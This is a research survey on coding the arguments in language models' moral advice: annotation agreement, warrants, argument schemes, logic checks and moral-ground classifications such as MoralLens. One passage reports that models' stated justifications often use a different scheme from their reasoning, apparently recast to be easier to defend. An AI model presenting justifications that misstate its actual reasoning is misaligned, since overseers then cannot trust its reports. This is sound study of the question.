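Trained annotators can divide simple texts into claims, premises and links reliably. Three of Peldszus and Stede's annotators, working from eight pages of guidelines, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for full diagrams and higher values for basic distinctions such as support versus attack. The microtexts they annotated are among the tidiest argumentative prose. The researchers asked most of the writers for about five segments, all relevant and at least one of them an objection, and then removed segments that strayed from the question.

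In their earlier study, the annotators had little training and varied in ability and motivation, and kappa for the full task was 0.384. With 71 possible labels for each segment, chance agreement was only 8 per cent, and the annotators agreed on 44 per cent of segments. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement, whereas a rare label can lower kappa even when annotators agree on most segments.

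Annotators also agree less on less tidy texts, and agreement falls further at the later steps. Annotators of online user comments reached a kappa of 0.76 on whether a text contains an argument, but 0.45 on labelling claims. Three annotators of German student peer reviews reached an alpha of 0.57 on claims and premises and 0.49 on the links between them.

Agreement falls from segments to links for several reasons. The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of segments. Five segments give 20 ordered pairs, and fifteen give 210. Many links also connect segments that aren't neighbours. In the microtexts, 44 per cent do, and Peldszus and Stede cite 63 per cent for an early version of the student essays. Disagreements about segments carry over too, since two annotators can't draw the same link if one has merged the segments it connects. A link also usually depends on a warrant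 that the text leaves out, so annotators who supply different warrants may connect the same statements differently.

### Language models as annotators

Recent studies have tested models on different parts of the procedure. Caputo, Greco and La Cava (*Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026) trained three small open models to mark and label segments in the student essays and in abstracts of medical trials. Pirozelli and colleagues built a pipeline that prompts a model for one step at a time, and ran it with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues (*LLMs for Argument Mining*, 2025) used over 2,000 online comments on six polarising topics, including abortion and gay marriage. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B a fixed list of arguments for each topic and asked which ones a comment used. Pietroń, Tomski and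 colleagues (*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, 2026) asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 whether a text argues for or against a thesis.

Scores below are F1 from 0 to 1 unless marked otherwise.

| Task | Texts | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark segments | Essays | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned (Caputo and colleagues) | 0.91 |
| Mark segments | Essays | Mistral 7B, a few examples in the prompt (same study) | 0.34 |
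| Label segments that a model marked | Essays | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned (same study) | 0.84 |
| Find links, starting from raw text | Essays | GPT pipeline (Pirozelli and colleagues) | 0.004 |
| Find links between reference segments | Essays | GPT pipeline (same study) | 0.23 |
| Find links between reference segments | Medical abstracts | GPT pipeline (same study) | 0.52 |
| Detect a listed argument | Comments | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned (Guida and colleagues) | 0.76 |
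| Support or attack, once the argument is known to be present | Comments | GPT-4o (same study) | 0.95 |
| For, against or no argument | Sentences on eight topics | GPT-5.2 (Pietroń and colleagues) | 78.0% accuracy |

Exact matching partly explains the near-zero score for links in essays, because a model that left out an opening "However" would miss the segment and every link to it. When Pirozelli and colleagues counted a 60 per cent overlap as a match, the F1 for essay segments rose from 0.33 to about 0.82. They conclude that segmentation is the main bottleneck. The essay results support this only in part, because the pipeline reached just 0.23 on links even when given the reference segments. A 2022 system by Morio and colleagues, trained for the task, had scored 0.56 on links while finding its own segments.

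The same pipeline did much better on 42 short textbook arguments, where it identified the main conclusion 92.5 per cent of the time. Two readers rated how it handled linked premises and undercuts at about 2.9 out of 3, although only eight of the arguments contained an undercut. The scores come from a single run per model, and the pipeline's diagrams varied considerably between runs.

Caputo and colleagues' results strongly support fine-tuning, but the training data has to match the text being annotated. Models trained on medical abstracts scored only 0.21 to 0.29 on marking segments in essays, while models trained on essays scored 0.68 to 0.79 on medical abstracts. Neither genre is much like moral advice, so a researcher who used one of these models would still need to test it on some human-annotated moral answers.

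Deciding which side an argument is on is easier for models than detecting whether a text uses the argument. Guida and colleagues' models were almost perfect at classifying support or attack when given comments known to use the argument, but much worse at detecting whether a comment used it. The best score fell to 0.59 when the models also had to classify the support or attack as explicit or implicit. Pietroń and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, with GPT-5.2 reaching 91.9 per cent on a second dataset, where every text argued for or against the thesis and "no argument" wasn't an option.

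Guida and colleagues also examined the errors of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the stronger models they tested. About two thirds of its detection errors were false positives, where it reported an argument but the annotators had found none. Among arguments against abortion rights, the share was 92 per cent. Many of these false positives came from angry or sarcastic comments, and aggressive wording also led the model to code implicit attacks as explicit. The model was significantly less accurate on long comments, which tend to be more nuanced.

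These models are now old, but Pietroń and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries still had trouble with implicit criticism, complex structures and the wording of the prompt. Polling the models with several differently worded prompts improved results, typically by 2 to 8 percentage points.

Length and nuance make chatbot advice harder to code, while anger is rarely a problem. If one model writes 80-word answers and another writes 600-word ones, an automated coder will probably make more mistakes on the longer answers, and readers could mistake the difference in errors for a difference in reasoning.

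### Lists, hedges and repetition

People wrote the texts in the standard corpora, mostly to defend a position. Model answers have habits that the usual guidelines don't cover.

Many answers are bulleted lists. A bullet such as "Her financial security" isn't a statement, so the annotator has to complete it ("telling her would protect her financial security") or leave it out. The layout also hides how the bullets are linked. Of five bullets under "Reasons to tell her", two may be the same worry about money and a third may be an example of it, but all five look like convergent premises.

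Hedges make it unclear what an answer claims. "You may want to consider telling her" could be a polite form of A1 or a refusal to commit. "Ultimately, this is your decision" could be padding or a premise about the user's right to choose. Recording a claim's strength in a separate code is safer than letting each annotator decide how much hedging stops a statement from counting as a claim.

Repetition inflates the number of claims and premises. If a model opens with its verdict, restates it after the reasons and ends with it again, a coder who treats each statement as new will count three claims, and will count a premise twice if it returns in the summary. Pirozelli and colleagues optionally merge paraphrases before drawing any links. Keeping each repetition as a segment with a "restates" link to the original preserves more information than merging, and doesn't inflate the count of reasons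 as long as the researcher leaves those segments out of it.

Human texts also contain "on the other hand" passages, and distinguishing author from opponent works well for them if the author takes a side, as Peldszus and Stede had told their writers to do. A model may set out both sides without choosing one, which leaves no main claim at the top of the diagram. The annotator can then treat "tell her" and "don't tell her" as two rival claims and attach the premises to each. It would be a mistake to invent a verdict to complete the diagram, because the lack of a verdict is itself a result to record.

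### Diagrams of thinking traces

Thinking traces also contain claims that the model tries out and then drops. For example, a trace behind Answer A might contain: "Suppose she already knows about the debts. Then there would be nothing to tell. But nothing in his message suggests that she knows." An annotator using an ordinary scheme might record "there would be nothing to tell" as a premise against telling her, although it holds only under a supposition that the model rejects in the next sentence.

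*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for such material. Its segments are sentences or parts of sentences, and eight labels describe their roles, including reasoning, planning, restatement, assumption and reflection (a comment on an earlier step, such as "I'm not sure"). Fourteen kinds of link run from earlier segments to later ones, showing for example that a step follows from another, restates it, begins to verify it or contradicts it. In the example above, "Suppose she already knows" is an assumption, the next sentence follows from it, and the last one attacks it. The paper compares five earlier schemes for model reasoning, four of which divide the text only into paragraphs.

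The human annotators agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.885 for segment labels and 0.919 for links. Agreement is usually lower on links than on labels, so this result is unusual. Several conditions probably helped. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, they all received the same segmentation, and the 31 traces were solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, where it is often explicit what each step depends on. The type of a link also follows largely from the labels at its ends. The best models, unlike the annotators, did much worse on links (0.646) than on segment labels (0.865).

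The diagrams make it possible to see which steps lead anywhere. In traces from reasoning models on mathematics and science problems, 79.6 per cent of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer. If moral traces are similar, a count of every premise in a trace would greatly overstate the reasons behind the verdict as the trace presents it. A better report would separate premises with a path to the verdict from those without one. The abandoned premises are still worth keeping, since they show what the model noticed. (A path in the text isn't evidence of cause, however. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a measure of how strongly one step influenced the wording of another, and it predicted the links no better than simply picking the nearest steps.)

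The closest Lee and colleagues come to moral text is a set of 24 debate statements, such as "We should prohibit flag burning", on which five models took a side and gave reasons. Gemini models coded the reasoning traces, and the human agreement figures don't cover them. The traces tended to go through one sub-argument after another, so the list-like form of final answers seems to begin in the traces.

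The scheme will have to be changed for moral dilemmas. An "attack" link means that one step contradicts or corrects another, but the promise in A4 counts against the advice to tell the sister without contradicting it. "Support" is also narrower than usual, since it connects two steps that reach the same statement independently. The scheme has no link for one consideration outweighing another.

Weighing also requires separate lines of reasoning to merge. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which also turns traces into graphs, reports that such merging is rare and that most traces are linear, with occasional branches. If a moral trace has that shape, the model may never have weighed the promise against the loss, or the annotation scheme may have had no way to record that it did. Telling these apart would require annotating moral traces by hand, using a scheme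 that includes a link for weighing.

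## Recovering unstated premises and naming patterns of inference

A link from A3 to A1 in an argument diagram shows that a possible loss supports telling the sister, but not why. A3 is a forecast about money, and A1 is a claim about what someone should do. On a widely held view that goes back to David Hume, facts alone never entail an "ought", so an argument from facts to a moral verdict needs at least one moral premise. Writers usually omit this premise because readers supply it without noticing. "She could lose her savings, so you should tell her" sounds complete because hardly anyone doubts that a serious loss calls for a warning. But a coder has to write the premise down to work out what the same reasoning would imply in other cases.

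### Two candidates for the missing premise

At least two warrants would join A3 to A1:

- General warrant: one should warn a person of a serious loss while she can still avoid it.
- Family warrant: one should warn a close relative of a serious loss while she can still avoid it.

The general warrant is stronger, because it implies the family warrant and not the other way round. Both lead to the verdict in Answer A, but if the woman were a colleague, only the general warrant would support the advice to tell her.

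A common rule of charity is to supply the weakest premise that completes the argument, so that writers aren't held to claims their argument doesn't need. Taken literally, the rule produces premises like "if she could lose her savings, you should tell her", which only repeats the argument as a conditional and doesn't apply to any other case. Coders need a premise more general than that but narrower than a sweeping principle, and the codebook should specify how general it must be. For instance, it could require a premise that also applies to people outside the story.

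Sometimes the rest of the answer favours one candidate. A5 mentions "a harm to someone else" rather than a harm to a relative, which is weak evidence for the general warrant. A5 also suggests that the warrant allows exceptions. If people had to warn others of serious losses whatever they had promised, the promise in A4 would make no difference and A5 would be unnecessary. Asking the model about the colleague would be a better test than rereading its answer.

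### Toulmin's model as a prompt

The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 model divides an argument into three core parts and three optional ones.

| Part | What it is | In Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The point the writer wants accepted | A1 |
| Grounds | The reasons given for it | A2 and A3 |
| Warrant | The assumption that links grounds and claim | Unstated |
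| Backing (optional) | Support for the warrant | Unstated |
| Qualifier (optional) | The degree of certainty | None |
| Rebuttal (optional) | A view that opposes the claim | A4 |

A5 has no slot of its own, because it answers the rebuttal.

In *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024) used Toulmin's model to get language models to state warrants. They gave a language model an argument followed by the words "According to Toulmin model" and took the claim and the grounds from its response. They then joined each ground to the claim with "therefore" and used the same prompt again to get a warrant for that pair.

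When the prompt named Toulmin, GPT-4 named a claim, a reason and a warrant for at least 99 per cent of arguments, and Llama 2 70B did so for 75 to 90 per cent. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to explain the logical steps in an argument, only 38 per cent of its responses discussed anything like one of these parts.

Gupta and colleagues hired two freelancers with graduate-level expertise in composition and rhetoric to judge warrants for 150 pairs of claims and reasons, half from news comments and half from Peldszus and Stede's microtexts. For each pair, the freelancers saw one warrant written by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by Llama 2, in random order. An acceptable warrant had to explain the link between the reason and the claim fully and be more than "if reason, then claim". It also had to be necessary for the claim to follow, whether or not the freelancers believed it.

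| Who wrote the warrant | Judged acceptable | Agreement between the two judges (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.7% | 0.24 |
| People | 45.7% | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.3% | 0.31 |

With kappas this low, other judges would probably have produced rather different percentages. The result still counts against grading warrants by comparing them with a human answer key. An automatic measure found little similarity between GPT-4's warrants and the human-written ones, yet the judges accepted more of GPT-4's. Also, a warrant is acceptable if it would complete the argument, as both candidates in the sister example would, even if the writer had a different one in mind.

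A warrant supplied for a moral argument can still leave out the moral premise. In one sample response, GPT-4 gave the claim that the state needs the death penalty to deter horrific crimes, and the warrant that the death penalty will deter criminals from committing them. Someone could accept that warrant and still hold that the state may never kill. This response comes from the method's first stage, and the method keeps only the warrants from the second. For any step that ends in an "ought", it is worth checking that the warrant contains a moral term.

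Researchers can count warrants once they are written out. Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 9,187 public comments about COVID-19 vaccines for children and grouped similar statements. The most common argument, which occurred 373 times, opposed approval because children face a low risk from the disease. Its warrant was that children don't need the vaccine. Some commenters stated this warrant and others left it out, so a count of explicit statements alone would have been too low.

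### Argument schemes and critical questions

An argument scheme is a pattern that many arguments share, whereas a warrant belongs to a particular argument. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued more than 60 schemes and paired each with critical questions about its weak points. *TRACE* (2026) calls a scheme a "defeasible template", meaning it gives a conclusion provisional support, not proof. A bad enough answer to a critical question removes that support.

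In the argument from positive consequences, the premise is that an action will have good consequences, and the conclusion is that someone should take that action. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) lists its critical questions: are the good consequences likely, might bad ones outweigh them, and are there good grounds for calling them good? Answer A uses the negative version, since it argues against silence because of the loss that silence could cause. A critic could ask how likely the loss is, and whether telling the sister would do worse damage.

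However, naming the scheme doesn't supply the warrant. The word "should" appears only in the scheme's conclusion, so the scheme has the same gap as Answer A. The scheme fits the general warrant and the family warrant equally well.

*EthiX* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) presents 686 arguments from 22 ethical debates on the website Kialo, each labelled with its argument scheme. The topics include euthanasia, the death penalty and cloning. In 52 per cent of cases the writer did not state the conclusion, so the annotators took it from the debate's main thesis or from the statement the argument was replying to. They then chose a scheme by answering a series of either-or questions, such as whether the argument relies on a source's opinion and whether its conclusion recommends an action.

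One answer can change a coder's path through the key. For "Access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people", the annotators answered no to the question of whether the action assists someone else, though another coder could easily have answered yes. Their path led them to classify the argument as one from positive consequences.

The annotators found 45 schemes, nearly half of them fewer than ten times, and kept the eight most common: example (120), values (118), positive consequences (96), cause to effect (87), expert opinion (81), negative consequences (78), alternatives (56) and analogy (50). To measure agreement, a second annotator labelled three of the debates, about 13 per cent of the arguments, after training and ten practice items. Kappa was 0.523. Agreement was low on cause to effect, probably because most arguments have an if-then shape that looks causal.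 Some arguments also fit two schemes. Citing the war on drugs to argue that banning abortion won't work, for instance, is both an argument from example and an argument from analogy.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues trained six classifiers on the labels. The best, ERNIE, reached an F1 of 0.63, against 0.08 for random guessing, and 0.52 on debates absent from its training data. Given the kappa, some of its errors may be labels that a second annotator would have chosen. Choosing among eight schemes is easier than coding free text, which also contains the rarer schemes.

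*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) applied argumentation schemes to the moral reasoning of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model gave an open-ended verdict on each of 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the main scheme in the reasoning before the verdict and, separately, in the justification after it. It also rephrased the scheme's critical questions to fit the case. The tested model answered these questions, and two judge models scored the answers.

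The answers were almost always relevant. Those that failed usually gave insufficient reasons, and low-scoring answers contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1.0 per cent of its defences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54.8 per cent. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't distinguish a justified concession from an evasion. If a critical question brings out that the sister may already know about the debts, a model that qualifies its advice is reasoning well but could lose marks.

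The most common scheme by far was value-based practical reasoning, in which someone recommends an action as a means to a goal that their values support. It accounted for about 72 per cent of the labels for reasoning and 67 per cent of those for justifications. The label is so broad that it distinguishes few texts, and it arguably fits both Answer A and Answer B. It isn't among the eight schemes in EthiX, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

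For every model whose reasoning the researchers could read, the justification used a different scheme from the reasoning on at least 20 per cent of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8 per cent in the reasoning to 16 per cent in the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their reasons in whatever form is easiest to defend in a short text. Labelling errors could also explain part of the difference, because one model assigned all the scheme labels and the study's 89.6 per cent agreement figure concerns failed answers, not schemes. Random errors alone wouldn't explain why arguments from consequences became twice as common, but a coder may treat long and short texts differently, and most of the reasoning texts were longer than the justifications.

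### Reconstructing arguments from an encyclopedia

When a chatbot gives advice, there is no reference answer for the premises it leaves unstated. Kierans and colleagues therefore built their reconstruction benchmark from arguments that philosophers had already set out in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the arguments from three articles and rewrote their premises and conclusions as explicit moral statements. Expert reviewers rejected about a third of the resulting arguments because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises didn't justify the conclusion, or the conclusion was trivial given the premises.

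One surviving argument has three premises, in shortened form:

1. False belief is bad in itself, even when it causes no pain.
2. Deception and promise-breaking cause false beliefs or attempt to.
3. Acts that cause things bad in themselves are wrong unless something overrides this.

The conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain. In everyday speech, people would probably leave out Premise 3, which links what is bad to what is wrong.

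The twelve models scored between 0.39 (DeepSeek R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Every model scored higher on recovering premises than on recovering a conclusion, by about 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues think this is because a model can find premises in the source passage but must combine several of them to reach a conclusion. If so, premise recovery mostly tests reading, and is weak evidence that a model could supply a premise that a text omits.

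The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared every statement in a model's answer with every statement in the key. Its kappa with a human rater was about 0.52, and the scores also depended heavily on how many statements a model gave. Suppose the key has one conclusion and a model lists four, one of them correct. Recall is 1, precision is 1/4, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

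On premise recovery, stating the number of premises raised the scores of four models by similar amounts.

| Model | Gain in F1 | Asked for all premises | Told the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.177 | 0.488 | 0.665 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.160 | 0.519 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.510 | 0.662 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.143 | 0.461 | 0.604 |

The number is a hint that no one has when reconstructing ordinary advice, but it doesn't add to a model's knowledge of ethics. Asking for exactly one conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200 because a single wrong guess scores zero.

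A correct answer could also score zero. Models often split the conclusion about deception and promise-breaking into two statements, "deception is wrong even when it causes no pain" and "breaking promises is wrong even when it causes no pain". The grader accepted only a single statement that matched the whole conclusion, so it gave an F1 of 0, even though the two halves together are equivalent to the conclusion in the key. Anyone who scores reconstructed premises against a key will have this problem, because an argument has no fixed number of premises.

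Format doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. Kierans and colleagues also gave five newer models the same improved instructions, which told them how answers would be graded and, for premise recovery, how many premises to expect. The average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Nearly all of its lead came from conclusion recovery, where it scored 0.73 and the others scored 0.44 to 0.52.

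The researchers acknowledge several limits. A single annotator built the answer key. One model generated all the arguments, and reviewers removed bad ones without adding any, so the key may contain only the readings that this model tends to produce. The researchers chose the grader by checking it against human grades for answers from two other models, so it may be less accurate on differently worded answers. Without a human baseline, it is unclear whether 0.51 is poor or close to what a philosopher would score. Parts of the key are also questionable. In the argument from deontology, the conclusion that one must never use people merely as a means without their consent nearly restates the premise that people have a right not to be used this way.

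### From values to precepts and from precepts to actions

A warrant is more specific than the value behind it. Someone who values loyalty still has to work out what loyalty requires of a brother who has made a promise to his sister's fiancé. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with the AMAeval benchmark to find out whether language models could serve as artificial moral assistants, systems that help people deliberate instead of deciding for them.

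They divide moral reasoning into two steps. The first takes a scenario $q$ and an abstract value $v$ and derives a precept $p$ for that scenario. The second takes the precept and a consequence $c$ of some action and decides whether the consequence satisfies the precept (1) or contradicts it (0):

$$\psi(q, v) = p_{q,v}, \qquad E(p_{q,v}, c) \in \{0, 1\}$$

In one scenario, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die. The value of sanctity yields the precept "uphold the sanctity of life", and helping the patient contradicts that precept.

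Galatolo and colleagues call the first step abductive and the second deductive. Abduction means looking for something that would imply a given fact. Here the fact is that a person is loyal in this situation, and the reasoner looks for a precept that would make the person loyal if followed. More than one precept can qualify. In the sister example, loyalty could yield "don't let your sister sign without knowing" or "keep the confidence of someone about to join the family". The second step wouldn't settle this conflict, because it checks each consequence against one precept at a time and can't weigh two precepts against each other.

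GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the scenarios, precepts and reasoning, including plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Human judges from a pool of eight rated each derivation from 1 to 4, or marked the value as irrelevant, and marked each evaluation as correct or incorrect. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for derivations and 0.70 for evaluations. Eighteen open models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, then rated the same reasoning and wrote their own.

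The models' ratings matched the human judges' 27 to 42 per cent of the time for derivations and 49 to 71 per cent of the time for evaluations. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because derivations had five possible ratings and evaluations had two. The reasoning that models wrote themselves allows a fairer comparison, because a trained classifier marked both steps as either good or bad. 17 of the 18 models did worse on deriving precepts than on applying them. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, scored 80 per cent on derivations and 98 per cent on evaluations. The classifier was right only 75 per cent of the time on test items, so the gap between the steps is more trustworthy than the scores. Galatolo and colleagues left out reasoning models, and the models they tested are now well behind the most capable ones.

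### Translating explanations into logic

Some researchers check moral explanations by translating them into a formal language and having a program test whether the conclusion can be proved from the premises. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo explained why acts such as crushing a frog are wrong and named the moral norm they violate. The model then translated its explanation into rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The researchers supplied general rules, such as that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. A solver worked backwards from each possible violation to check whether the rules proved it. If the solver couldn't prove the violation the model had named, the model had to supply missing premises and try again.

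| | 166 easier statements | 145 harder statements |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, model asked to reason step by step | 22.9% | 10.3% |
| Valid, first attempt with the new method | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| Valid, after three rounds of repair | 65.1% | 55.2% |

People who examined a sample of the invalid explanations found that, on average, 82.1 per cent were missing a plausible premise that would have made them valid. Most of the failures were therefore gaps like the one in Answer A, not incoherent arguments.

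Repairing the gaps improved correctness only slightly. On the easier statements, the F1 for naming the right violation was 54.5 out of 100 with step-by-step reasoning and 57.6 after three rounds of repair, while people scored 85.1. "Valid" in this study means that the solver and the model arrived at the same violation, which can be the wrong one. The proofs are also looser than ordinary logic, because the solver accepts words with similar meanings as matches. It proved that crushing a frog is physical harm by matching "pushing force" to "physical harm", with a similarity score of 0.823, and the same match would make nudging a frog off the road count as harm.

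Stricter work formalizes ethical theories themselves. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) uses a logic of obligation to express Kant's rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow without contradiction. A theorem prover then searches for proofs or counterexamples. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that theorem provers helped reveal hidden problems in an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. This is the strongest case for formal checks, since a proof that lacks a needed premise fails in a prover, whereas a human reader might fill the gap out of familiarity.

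But it is easy to make an argument valid. Adding "if she could lose her savings, you should tell her" makes Answer A's main step valid, and a similar conditional would do the same for Answer B. The proof doesn't show whether the added premise is true, or whether the model relied on it. Classical validity also fits moral advice poorly, because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, while new information often removes the support for a moral verdict, as it would if the sister turned out to know about the debts already. Argument schemes allow for this, since they give only provisional support.

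A formal check also depends on the translation into logic. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used the Z3 solver to check whether dilemmas from classic novels were real conflicts. A language model wrote each situation $P$ and two duties $D_1$ and $D_2$ as logical formulas. The solver then tested whether each duty was compatible with the situation and the two duties together were not. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The sister's case would pass too if someone encoded it with only two options, telling her and keeping quiet. But the user could also press the fiancé to tell her himself before she signs, which would protect her savings without breaking the promise. The solver can't detect an option that the translation left out.

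## Classifying the moral grounds a model gives

Each warrant is specific to one argument, so warrants are hard to count across thousands of answers. Many researchers therefore record the moral ground instead, a broader category chosen from a fixed list of kinds of reason. The list limits what they can find. If it has no entry for promises, for example, a study can't show that people appeal to promises more often than models do.

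### Where the list comes from

Researchers have drawn lists of grounds from samples of answers, from ethical theory and from moral psychology.

For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) read about 100 model answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and identified 16 moral grounds, which became a coding scheme called MoralLens. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A classifier extracted 3,783 different value expressions from the explanations that commenters and models gave for their verdicts. Software grouped similar expressions, and five annotators revised the groups into a list of 60 values.

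Russo and colleagues used the list to show that models draw on a narrower range of values than people do. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of mentions in the models' explanations but 35.2 per cent in people's. Autonomy made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

The contrast is probably too large to be caused by the list of values, but the ranking of values is less certain. The software's best grouping scored 0.09 on a scale from -1 to 1 for how cleanly the groups separate, so the annotators had to draw many of the boundaries themselves. They kept care, compassion and well-being separate. If they had merged the three, the combined value would have replaced autonomy as the models' most common, at 30.2 per cent.

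Coders can take their categories from ethical theory before reading any answers. Researchers often turn to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that there are several basic "prima facie" duties, each of which counts for or against an act and none of which always overrides the others. His original list, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) summarizes, contained fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023), he later treated justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence, which left five. The philosopher Robert Audi expanded the list to ten, with truthfulness, promise-keeping, freedom and respectfulness as separate duties, according to a review of *The Good in the Right* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

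Choosing a moral theory doesn't settle how many codes a scheme needs. Ross's duty of fidelity, for example, covers both lying and breaking promises, so a coder using his list would give both the same code.

From moral psychology, researchers usually take the foundations of Moral Foundations Theory. The sister example comes out differently under each list.

| List | Answer A (warn her of the loss) | Answer B (family first) |
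|---|---|---|
| Drawn from answers to this question | Harm, promise | Family loyalty, promise |
| MoralLens, drawn from answers about car crashes | Other | Other |
| Audi's ten principles | Harm or beneficence, promise | Promise |
| Moral foundations | Care | Loyalty |

Under MoralLens the two answers look the same, because its grounds concern whom a car should save.

Audi's principles do not include one for family, so the only ground a coder can record for Answer B is the promise, which Answer B overrides. Ross allowed for duties that combine several basic ones, and explained the duty to obey the law as a mixture of gratitude, fidelity and beneficence. A coder could explain family loyalty in a similar way, but B2 mentions neither gratitude nor doing good.

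Answer A is also harder to code than it looks. The principle about harm forbids injuring people, but if the user keeps quiet, the danger to the sister's savings comes from the fiancé. Strictly, preventing a loss that someone else causes falls under beneficence. Many coders would probably choose "harm" anyway, because A5 uses the word.

The moral foundations separate the two answers best, but they have no obvious category for a promise. The coding also depends on how a project words its definitions. Quan and colleagues defined violations of care as emotional or physical harm, so losing savings would count only if it caused distress. In their definitions, violations of loyalty involve public behaviour that threatens a group's reputation. Families count as groups, but keeping a secret from a sister isn't public, so a strict coder wouldn't record silence as disloyal.

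### MoralLens and its index

Samway and colleagues applied their list to trolley problems, in which someone must decide who lives and who dies. They wrote 640 vignettes in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill one of two groups of one to five people. The people varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. Dozens of models, all released by spring 2025, had to choose whom to save and give their reasons.

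The researchers assigned half of the 16 grounds to consequentialism and half to deontology. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the reasons in each answer, along with the definitions of the grounds. It listed the grounds it found from most to least relevant, with an average of 1.72 per answer.

| Counted as consequentialist | Counted as deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the greater number | Treat everyone as morally equal |
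| Save whoever will live longer | Choose at random |
| Save whoever will contribute more to society | Save the vulnerable |
| Save whoever has contributed more in the past | Save the disadvantaged |
| Save whoever has more dependents | Save the innocent over wrongdoers |
| Save whoever would inspire others | Follow the law |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Give weight to the well-being of animals |
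| Save the weak, so that everyone might survive | Save humans over animals |

The index is the consequentialist share of the grounds minus the deontological share:

$$\text{index} = s_C - s_D$$

Samway and colleagues' index runs from -1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). They weighted each ground by the inverse of its rank, so the most relevant ground in an answer counts 1, the next 1/2 and the next 1/3. Suppose an answer's main ground is the number of lives and its second is that everyone is equal. The consequentialist share is then $1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3$ and the deontological share is 1/3, so the index, which is the difference between them, is 1/3. With equal weights it would be 0.

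To validate the judge model, the researchers compared its labels with human ones. It reached a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.859 and an F1 of 0.820. (A single F1 always lies between precision and recall. This one is lower than both, which suggests that the researchers scored each answer separately and averaged the results.)

The figures come from a small sample. One graduate student in machine learning assessed 64 answers, and another assessed eight of the same answers, agreeing with the first at a kappa of 0.808. At 1.72 grounds per answer, 64 answers contain about 110 labels, an average of about seven for each of the 16 grounds. That is enough to show that the judge model works reasonably well overall, but not that it recognizes any particular ground. The answers also came from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and all the prompts asked for reasons before the verdict.

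Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when they were equal. Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam-style test of general ability, were more consequentialist than weaker models in the unequal cases and more deontological in the equal cases. These two trends largely cancelled out, so the overall index had no significant correlation with ability (r = -0.233, p = 0.22).

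The index also varied with the type of choice. When models gave their reasons first, it averaged 0.364 for choices between age groups and -0.143 for choices between genders. Models often argued from the years of life a person had left, an argument that isn't available when the choice is between a man and a woman.

Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, but the index could swing between equal and unequal groups even if a model applied the same theory throughout. When both groups have two people, nobody can appeal to the greater number, and a consequentialist who sees no other difference in outcomes would call the options equal and suggest tossing a coin. MoralLens codes both statements as deontological. When the groups are unequal, it codes "save the greater number" as consequentialist, although many deontologists would also save five people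 over one if doing so violated nobody's rights.

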